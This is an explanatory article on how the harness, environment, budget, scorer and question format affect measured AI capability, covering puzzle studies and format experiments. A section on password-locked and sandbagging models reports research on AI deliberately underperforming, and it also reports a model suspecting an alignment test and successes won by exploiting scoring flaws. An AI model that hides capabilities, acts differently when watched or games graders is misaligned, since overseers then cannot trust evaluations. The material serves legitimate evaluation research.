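# How test format and the surrounding system affect an AI model's measured capability

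## What is being tested: the model, the harness and the conditions of the run

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying a grading rule to the result. Developers publish evaluation scores when they release a model, and governments and safety researchers use them to judge whether a system could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks. The score is usually reported under the model's name, as in "model X gets 70%". But a program has to pass the model the question, provide or withhold tools, stop it when the time is up and send the result to a grader. Changing that program can change the score even when the model stays the same.

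### A model on its own

The model is the trained network, which only turns an input into an output. For a language model, both are text, which the computer handles as tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding agent, describes how, in a single call, software converts the prompt into input tokens, the model produces output tokens one after another, and software converts those back into text. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens combined that it can handle in one call. Programs normally reach a model through an API (application programming interface), a service that accepts and returns text and hides the tokens from the caller.

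*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines a bare model as one that keeps no memory from one call to the next and has no means of acting. A chat seems continuous only because a program sends the earlier messages with each new one. A bare model can write a plausible fix for a bug described to it, but it can't open the file, apply the fix or find out whether it works.

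For years, most evaluations consisted of one prompt, one answer and one grade. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, recalls that early models could only continue a text, so evaluators put three to eight or more worked examples in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. They then either compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, or let it write an answer and matched that against a key. When developers began training models to follow instructions, the worked examples gradually disappeared, the questions became more open, and evaluators started using other language models as judges. Most of what could go wrong was still in the formatting of the prompt.

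### From questions to tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method, so that many systems can take the same test. Question-answering benchmarks no longer separate recent models well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models scoring within a narrow band near the top of two hard multiple-choice exams, where a reader can learn very little from a small gap. These exams also differ from most work because the input never changes, the system answers once, and nothing in the world responds to the answer.

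Evaluators turned to agents, which work through a task in many steps and look at the result of each action before choosing the next. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, gives the system a bug report from a popular Python project and runs the project's tests on the repaired code. Terminal-Bench sets command-line tasks, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from source. GAIA asks general-purpose assistants questions that require tools such as a web browser. *Schema* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as a set of small visual games on a 64×64 grid, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing.

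ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the change of format altered the thing under measurement. Its two predecessors were static puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' own report, calls the interactive version the first major change of format since 2019. The score now depends on economy as well as success. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the rule: for each level, divide a human baseline's number of actions by the system's number, then square the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore earns a quarter of the marks for that level. (How much purpose-built software a contestant may bring to these games is a matter of dispute.)

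### The parts around the model

A model's harness is the software that supplies it with prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. Many writers call it a scaffold or a wrapper. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word to the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart. Software engineers borrowed it for the scripts that run code under controlled conditions, and machine-learning researchers then borrowed it for programs that administer benchmarks.

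The word "harness" can refer to two different pieces of software in the same test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records every step and adds up the grades, from the agent harness, which lets the model act. Used alone, "harness" usually means the agent harness. Familiar examples are the coding tools Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI.

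Macedo gives four conditions for calling something an agent harness, and argues for each by describing what happens without it. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, the model can neither observe nor change anything outside its context window. Without context management, old output accumulates until it crowds out relevant information. Without controls that work whether or not the model follows instructions, the system acts, but nobody can tell whether it did what it reports.

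The environment is what the model acts on, such as a code repository, a terminal or a game, and the model's actions change its state. The boundary between environment and harness is partly a convention. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) counts the sandbox, the sealed-off area in which an agent's code runs, as part of the harness. In Terminal-Bench, the sealed container comes with the task, along with the instruction, the tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Swapping one harness for another may therefore change the sandbox too, and readers need to know whether it did.

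The evaluator also sets a budget of tokens, attempts, time and money for a task, and the choice of unit affects what the budget limits. Wiedmann and colleagues capped their agents at 5, 10 or 20 minutes and set no token limit, because running code took most of the time and a token limit would have limited only the text the agents wrote.

The scorer, which may be a program, a person or another language model with a list of criteria, grades the result. It may look at the transcript or the outcome. Anthropic defines the transcript as the full record of a run and the outcome as the state of the environment at the end. The two can differ, for example when an AI travel agent says it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation.

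The last component is safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitors that limit what a deployed system will do. Refusal training changes the model's weights, but filters and monitors are separate from the model, so an evaluator can test the same model with or without them.

### One bug through the loop

Anthropic illustrates all these parts with an example coding task. The agent must fix a website login that accepts an empty password.

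The harness first builds the context. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the context contains general instructions, a list of the available tools with their parameters (one of them runs commands), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. The harness sends all of this to the model through the API.

The model's first output is probably a request for a tool, such as a command that prints the file containing the password check. This request is only text in an agreed format until the harness reads it and runs the command. The harness then appends the printed file to the context and calls the model again with the full text. The model's next output is an edit to the file, which the harness applies. The model then outputs a request to run the tests. If one fails, for example because the new code rejects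 an empty password but still accepts a missing one, the harness adds the error message to the context and the model outputs another edit.

The context grows with every round. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request, enough to fill the context window. To prevent this, Codex compacts the context when it passes a set length, replacing the history with a shorter version that keeps what the agent needs to continue.

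The loop stops when the model writes an ordinary message to the user instead of requesting another tool. Other harnesses give the model a tool for submitting its answer, and any harness can end the run when the budget runs out. The scorer then grades the run. In Anthropic's example, it runs one test for an empty password and one for a missing password, and checks that the security log recorded a blocked login. A language model can also grade the quality of the code. The agent gets no credit for saying it fixed the bug if the tests fail.

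All this makes up one trial. A second trial of the same task may go differently, since a model's output varies from run to run. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each of their set-ups five times, and in 42% of the set-ups the agent finished on some runs but not others.

### The agent as H[M]

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as $H[M]$, a model $M$ inside a harness $H$, and divides the harness into six functions. The examples in the right-hand column continue with the login bug.

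| Function | What the harness does | In the login task |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Turns raw feedback into something the model can use | Cuts thousands of lines of test output down to the failing test and its error |
| Context | Selects and formats the text for the next call | Puts the bug report, the tool descriptions and the password file into the prompt |
| Control | Manages calls, retries, recovery and stopping | Calls the model again after the failed test |
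| Act | Maps the model's output to a real operation | Writes the proposed edit into the file |
| Update | Saves memory and files between steps | Stores a note that the empty-password case passes and the missing-password case fails |
| Govern | Enforces permissions, budgets, checks and the final handoff | Blocks a command that would delete the user database |

One step of the loop then looks like this:

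$$o_t = \text{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t), \qquad c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\leq t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the raw signal from the environment at step $t$, $\mu_t$ is the memory the harness has kept, and $o_t$ is the observation the harness makes from both. The harness assembles the context $c_t$ from the goal $g$, the observations so far and the memory. The model enters only in the last expression, where it generates an output $y_t$ from $c_t$. Beyond its training, the model therefore has only the information in the text that the harness composed. The harness then determines what to execute, and one output may lead to several actions or to none.

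Guo and colleagues divide the harness into nearly the same six parts. Gertler and colleagues prefer eight, and their most useful addition is to separate the sandbox from the permission rules, because each can fail while the other holds. An agent can damage files inside a sealed workspace, and a strict approval policy can't restrain a process that has escaped the sandbox. Six parts are enough for interpreting a capability score. Zhang and colleagues leave the environment and the criteria for success outside $H$, so even a full description of $H[M]$ doesn't describe the test.

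### What a score depends on

Put together, the parts give

$$\text{score} = f(\text{model}, \text{harness}, \text{environment}, \text{format}, \text{budget}, \text{scorer}).$$

Format covers how the system receives the task and returns its answer, for example whether a question is multiple choice or free text, and whether the system gets a picture or a description of one. Safeguards have no separate term in the formula because they act through the model or the software around it. The formula lists what the score depends on, but it doesn't show how large each effect is or whether the effects simply add up. Because the score depends on all the inputs together, it can't be read as a measure of just one of them.

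If the login task is marked as failed, the results table shows a zero whatever the cause. The model may be unable to reason about authentication. But the harness may have cut off the error message that explained the problem, or the environment may have lacked a library that the tests needed. The run may have reached its time limit one edit too early. A filter may have mistaken a request about bypassing passwords for the start of an attack. The scorer may also have been at fault. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found tests that expect a script at a particular file path, even though the instructions don't specify a path.

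A pass can mislead too. Lambert cites an open model that, in 24% of its SWE-bench runs, searched the project's version history for the later change that fixed the bug. That behavior reflects what the environment made available at least as much as the model's programming skill.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviews 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and concludes that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. Jarmak acknowledges that the strength of the evidence varies by topic, and the conclusion gives no rate for such failures. Zhang and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a crossed experiment in which changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models on the same tasks.

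### Four things a claim can be about

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the unit under test as $S = (M, H, E, U)$, where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment, and $U$ the user or institution that sets the goal and grants the authority to act. They point out that "model performance" is often a property of the whole system. Their formula also helps to sort capability claims into four layers by how much of the system each claim covers.

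The narrowest layer is the model. "Model X can find authentication bugs" is a claim about the trained network, so it should still hold when the harness changes. But every test of an agent tests a model inside some harness, $H[M]$, so anyone who makes this claim is inferring it from results in particular set-ups.

A claim about a model in a stated configuration stays closer to the evidence than a claim about the model alone. The configuration is the exact combination under test: model version, reasoning setting (how much the model works through before it answers), harness, tools, safeguards, serving and budget. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of physical engineering, has a configuration table that lists 14 models and eight harnesses, with the version number of each harness. *PLE* runs each model three times per task at its highest reasoning setting, with no internet access and a limit of six hours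 per run. It also names the language model that judges the written work. The data directly support a claim such as "Model X in this harness, under these limits, solved this share of these tasks."

The deployed product is what a customer gets. The company picks the default settings, adds safeguards and revises the harness, sometimes without changing the model, so a claim about the product needs a date. A product can also improve without any change in the model's judgement. If the login agent gains permission to browse the web, for example, it can do more with the same weights. Zhu and Cai separate better choice of actions from access to more tools and from better checking and recovery, and warn that people call all three "autonomy".

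Finally, results depend on the people using the product. An unattended run of $H[M]$ can't establish that "developers fix security bugs faster with this tool", because that is a claim about developers. People differ in what they tell the agent, how long they let it work and which model they select. Wiedmann and colleagues make the same point about agents in general, that a score from one configuration need not predict what another user will get. People also notice or miss mistakes, and they can take over halfway. An evaluator has to include people in the test to measure how much this helps or hurts.

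## What it means to say that a model has a capability

The claim that a model can find authentication bugs is broader than any set of test results, because "can" also covers configurations that nobody has tried.

### Capability, performance, propensity and usefulness

A model has a capability if it reliably succeeds at a kind of task under some conditions, and succeeds because it is doing that task. Performance is what the model did under one set of conditions, such as fixing seven out of ten login bugs in a particular harness.

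Propensity is how often a model does something in ordinary use. A chat model may be able to write hate speech but almost never do so. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, recommend measuring and reporting propensity as well as capability, because people who deploy a model often care about both.

Usefulness depends on who is using the model and what success is worth to them. Suppose a model finds a working attack on one attempt in fifty and each attempt costs \$2. A 2% success rate is poor, but the expected cost of a success is \$2 / 0.02 = \$100, which an attacker might be willing to pay. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost per success alongside the success rate.

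The word "reliably" needs a threshold. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim \mathcal{P}}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau,$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the set $Q$, $p$ is a way of wording the prompt, $m$ is the score and $\tau$ is a baseline that the average must clearly exceed. The result must also survive small changes of wording. A capability that prompting, or direct intervention on the model's internal activity, can bring out is "latent". One that requires further training is "absent".

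*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a given task within a compute budget. Above $\delta$, the model solves the task reliably, and below a tiny $\epsilon$, success is practically impossible. For many tasks the probability falls in between, and the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Saying only that the model "can" or "cannot" do such a task hides this variation. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation and not a diagnosis, since ambiguous wording or a misread answer can also cause a failure.

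### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas a monolingual English speaker who fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

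Firestone (2020) applied this distinction to image-recognition networks in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Developmental psychologists had long needed it to study babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity but may simply have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall.

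Machines have constraints of their own. Some image classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, so they cannot answer "stripes" when shown a meaningless striped pattern. They confidently label it "crossword puzzle", an error no person seems likely to make. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, the participants' choices agreed with the machines' more often than chance would predict.

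The distinction can also help researchers confirm that an inability is real. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone's machine example is a test in which nine networks judged whether two shapes were the same. For one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The networks chose between the same two answers as people, and blurred vision could not explain the gap. Firestone concludes that those architectures probably lacked the ability, but allows that another test might reveal it.

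### The conditional analysis

Evaluators can't observe competence directly, so they need a definition that connects it to something they can observe. Harding and Sharadin start from what they take to be the working view in machine learning, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. These conditions include everything outside the trained network, such as the prompt, the method for choosing each output token and any filters.

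They argue that this view counts coincidental successes as capabilities. Suppose a user instructs a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't done the addition. Memorised test answers raise the same problem on a larger scale. The problem also arises with BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by relying on shortcuts such as counting shared words. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

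Harding and Sharadin therefore borrow from an old account of human ability, on which a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Their version for machines is that a model can do X if there are background conditions in which, across many examples, it succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. They call this "trying" for short, without implying that the model has intentions. In symbols, with $B$ for the background conditions and $\delta$ for the required reliability:

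$$M \text{ can do } X \iff \exists B:\; P(\text{success at } X \mid M \text{ tries } X,\, B) \geq \delta.$$

They also propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when a relevant part of the input changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant part does. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing "plus" with a plus sign should not. The model that always answers 57 fails the first check, and a model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second.

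To evaluate a model, the tester runs many examples under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and looks for any set of conditions in which the rest reliably succeed. If few outputs remain, the evidence is weak. The test for trying is also limited in tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input is relevant, so the second check, which needs irrelevant changes, can rarely be applied.

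The definition explains why safety training can leave a dangerous capability in place. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. It makes the model much less likely to try harmful tasks, but a clever prompt or a little more training can often reverse the effect. Likewise, a perfect content filter stops a product from producing hate speech without removing the underlying model's ability to produce it.

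Perfect safety training is a harder case. Suppose no prompt could get the model to attempt the task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin's possible fix is to require that success be practically open to the model, meaning that the model has a real probability of taking some action that would lead to it.

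### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

The definition requires success under some conditions, not under all of them. Evaluators often infer from this that a test result is a lower bound on capability. The argument has five steps:

1. A model has a capability if at least one permitted set of conditions brings out reliable success.
2. Genuine, reliable success in a test shows that such conditions exist, because the test has just supplied them.
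3. Failure in a test can come from a missing capability, but also from the prompt, the harness, the budget, a refusal, a broken task or deliberate underperformance.
4. No evaluator can try every permitted set of conditions.
5. Failure alone therefore doesn't prove inability, and the best result so far may fall short of the best possible one.

If $p(B)$ is the true rate of genuine success under conditions $B$, then

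$$\max_{B \,\in\, \text{tested}} p(B) \;\leq\; \max_{B \,\in\, \text{permitted}} p(B),$$

because the tested conditions are a subset of the permitted ones. The inequality holds for true rates of genuine success. It doesn't hold automatically for a published score, which luck, leaked answers or a lax scorer can inflate.

A high score is therefore a reason to check the second step. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

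The third step matters when a score is low. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. Treating the first score as the model's limit would have understated its capability by nearly half.

A natural objection is that this makes it impossible to show that a model cannot do something. However often the model fails, someone can reply that a better prompt would have worked. A developer could then never show that a model is unable to help build a weapon, because no evidence could refute the claim that it can but nobody has found out how.

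A claim that a model can't do something should state how much effort went into getting it to succeed. An evaluator can write "this model didn't do X in this harness, with this budget, after two weeks of work by an engineer who was trying to make it succeed" instead of "this model can't do X". The longer claim implies a prediction that another team with the same resources would also fail, which that team can refute by succeeding. The effort spent varies considerably. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models and less on the others, and treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

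Repeated failures also let an evaluator estimate an upper bound on the success rate. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of 300 independent failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 1%. After 300 failures, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate *in that configuration* is below about 1%. This bound doesn't apply to a different harness. To make a claim beyond the tested configuration, the evaluator has to remove the other explanations for failure one at a time, as Firestone describes.

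This answers the objection but narrows the claim. A claim about what a model can do given two weeks of effort doesn't cover an attacker who spends a year, or a method that someone invents later. How useful the claim is depends on how well the tester's effort matches that of the people it is supposed to cover.

### A fixed quantity or a curve

Evaluators often write as if each model had a fixed level of capability, which tests measure more or less well. This fits the idea of competence. The weights don't change when the prompt does, so a better prompt seems to reveal more of the capability the model already had. It also makes models easy to rank, since each gets one number.

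The other view is that capability is a curve showing how success changes with resources. OpenAI takes this position, calling capability "often resource-dependent rather than a fixed quantity". If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, as it was with token budgets in some cyber evaluations, the highest score does not establish the model's maximum.

Repeated attempts show how much the curve matters. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

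$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a probability of $p = 0.02$ of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 2% with one attempt and about 87% with a hundred, even though its weights are the same. The larger figure has practical value only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when a program can check the result and hard when the output is something like a legal strategy.

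The curve view is better, as an example from Harding and Sharadin shows. They imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Any text has some chance of coming out, so with unlimited attempts the program would eventually write a correct proof of any provable theorem. Nobody would say that it can do mathematics. Yet if a model's "true" capability means its success with no limit on resources, the random program has every capability there is. A sensible claim about capability therefore has to include a budget, and it describes a point or a stretch of the curve. The model stays fixed, and so does the shape of its curve under given conditions.

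Two models' curves may also cross, so that one is better with a small budget and the other with a large one. In that case, which model is more capable depends on the budget.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A 2025 dispute about puzzles shows what goes wrong when the two sides test different capabilities. Apple's study *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers used puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, and a simulator checked every move.

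In the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out the complete list of moves without tools, and one illegal move counted as failure. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens. Each model produced 25 samples at each size.

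Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in generalisable reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. Listing every move of a large puzzle takes a lot of text, and one model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The Apple team had included cases with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and had marked the models wrong for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a short program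 that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of moves, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

The complaint about River Crossing was correct. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs and pointed out that most of the models they tested already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

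The complaint about output length was much weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, and the models failed well before that. Lawsen also argued that models chose to cut their answers short, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that chose to abbreviate would leave moves out, but these models wrote illegal ones, so in the terms of the conditional analysis they were trying and failing.

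Later experiments support this. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the one-pass test with up to eight disks and a 30,000-token limit. No answer reached the limit, so it was not the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) let Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves at a time and continue from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of it working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving back and forth without end.

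The same study's River Crossing results support the critics. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved valid cases with as many as 100 pairs. Those large cases used a four-person boat, which makes the puzzle easy, and the model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. But it had little difficulty with a two-person boat, the setting in which the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. That failure therefore does not apply to all reasoning models.

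Compounding errors explain part of the sudden collapse. If a model gets each Hanoi move right 99.7% of the time, it completes 31 moves on about 91% of attempts, 255 moves on about 46%, and 1,023 moves on about 5%. Its accuracy on whole puzzles would fall sharply even though it handled single moves equally well. But compounding can't explain all of the collapse. With a constant error rate, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same move whatever the size of the puzzle, and Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks even though it had gotten past move 100 with ten.

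*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) separates "natural" capability, measured with no help, from "intrinsic" capability, measured after supplying what the task presupposes. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did something similar in their most informative experiment, where they put the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in the prompt. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models' main difficulty was carrying out the method over many steps rather than knowing it. *LEAD* (2026) continues this line of work with a set-up that separates choosing the wrong move from losing track of the disks.

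Whether to allow tools depends on which capability is being tested. Shojaee and colleagues compared their ban on tools to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher already has the answer and wants to see the working. That is a fair reason to ban tools in a test of unaided execution, but it doesn't justify ignoring a program the model writes to print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi. Such a program is still weak evidence of reasoning, because the standard solution is in many textbooks and the model may have recalled it.

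These 2025 models could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, but they could not reliably write out several hundred moves one by one under any of the conditions tried. The two findings are compatible, and neither settles whether the models could "reason", because that word covers far more than either task.

### Password-locked models

The puzzles leave some doubt about what the models could have done under other conditions. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided that doubt in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding a capability. They trained language models to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. An evaluator without the password would see an ordinary weak model.

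The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) often restored it fully after a few high-quality demonstrations. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even those behind a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked, but less reliably.

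On the conditional analysis, a locked model has the capability whether or not the prompt contains the password, because a prompt with the password is one of the background conditions. The behavioural test for trying is less useful here, because a locked model that imitates a weak one may give wrong answers that vary with the question, as they would in a sincere attempt. An evaluator could easily conclude that the model tried and failed when it was hiding the capability.

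Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and so produces a second model, whose success is only indirect evidence of what the first could do. Harding and Sharadin argue that this evidence is good when the fine-tuning is very small compared with the original training, and they suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the amount of fine-tuning required. The password experiments support the inference from the second model to the first, because a handful of examples is far too few to teach a weak model advanced skills from scratch and the researchers knew in advance what was hidden.

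Later work made hidden abilities harder to recover. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built locked models that resisted more elicitation methods. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team build models that underperformed on purpose and another team try to identify them, which it couldn't do reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

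In all these experiments, people trained the model to hide an ability. Whether a model would do so without such training is a separate question about propensity. OpenAI describes a test in which the safety group Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might get its knowledge removed or its release blocked. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on that suspicion.

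## Question format, input channel and human users

The form of a test affects the score, so an evaluator can miss a capability even when nobody has hidden it. The model may have to choose an answer or write one, the question may be given as text or as a picture, and a person may use the model's output to give the final answer. Each of these differences can change the score by ten points or more with the same model and subject matter.

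### Picking an answer and writing one

A multiple-choice question always includes the right answer, so a model that knows nothing about the subject still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. There is a standard correction for this. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With $k$ options, its expected score $s$ is

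$$s = K + \frac{1-K}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K = \frac{s - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, a score of 70% on four-option questions implies that it knows (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% of the answers. With ten options, the same model would score 64%, because random guesses are right less often.

The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea, but often a model knows enough to rule out some of the options. Suppose a second model knows only 40% of the answers but can eliminate two of the four options on each remaining question. It guesses right on half of those, so it also scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 70%. The corrected score is 60%, although the model could write only 40% of the answers unaided. The two models tie on the multiple-choice test but would score 20 points apart on an open-ended one.

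Models appear to rely heavily on the answer options in multiple-choice questions. The February draft of *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. Chandak and colleagues showed that the options alone often give away the answer to questions from popular benchmarks. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above", and accuracy fell by as much as 70.9%, which suggests that the models had been picking the least wrong option. Myrzakhan and colleagues found that accuracy was about 25 points lower on average when models had to write the answer themselves.

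Multiple-choice options can also lower a score, because a wrong option may state a popular misconception that the model would not have produced on its own. Models also tend to pick certain answer letters regardless of the answers beside them, so reordering the options can change the result.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the scoring program finds the answer in the model's output. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before choosing a letter, and it may mention other letters first. When Gringras's scoring program took the last valid letter instead of the first, Llama 4's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. Open questions with a numerical answer have the same problem. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a blog post about the study, Gringras recalls an exercise in which government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics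 benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to token limits and to how each institute's software extracted the answer.

### The same items in both formats

The October revision of *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) directly compares multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Gringras gave 220 items from five benchmarks, each in both formats, to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered every version once in a single call and once in a set-up that merged three answers into one, which produced 4,400 records. A program checked the multiple-choice letters against a key, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open answers.

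Three of the benchmarks measure safety-related behaviour. The sycophancy items present a user with strong opinions to test whether the model simply agrees. BBQ consists of questions about short passages that invite a stereotype. Some passages don't reveal who did what, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The other two, MMLU (a general-knowledge exam) and a set of factual questions about AI, served as controls.

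| Benchmark | Items | Good answers, multiple choice | Good answers, open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

(The BBQ change comes from unrounded percentages.)

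The models looked less sycophantic, more truthful and less biased when they wrote their own answers, but also less knowledgeable. All five scored lower on MMLU, which fits the idea that recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. But some of the questions made little sense without their options. Three of the 50 referred to the options in their wording, and excluding them reduced the gap in the single-call tests from 8.8 points to 6.0. For some of the questions that models got right only in multiple-choice form, they had responded to the open version by asking for the missing information.

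On sycophancy, Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%, so each model ranks first in one of the two formats. Scores may have risen in general because the multiple-choice version lists the agreeable answer as an option. On BBQ, the best and worst models were 6.7 points apart in multiple choice but only 2.5 points apart in open answers, so most of the apparent difference in bias between them was present only in multiple choice.

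Gringras acknowledges that the scoring method changed along with the format, so a lenient judge could also have raised the open-ended scores. If the judge had been lenient about everything, scores on the two control benchmarks should have risen too, and neither did. But the judge worked from different instructions for each benchmark, so it may have been lenient on bias and strict on knowledge. The control on facts about AI also has only ten items, with a 95% confidence interval from −16 to +15 points. An AI audit of 30 open BBQ answers found none that the judge had wrongly passed, but no humans have re-scored the answers blind.

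It is therefore unclear how much of each gap comes from the models' behaviour and how much from the judge. Either way, comparing one model's multiple-choice score with another's open-ended score is misleading.

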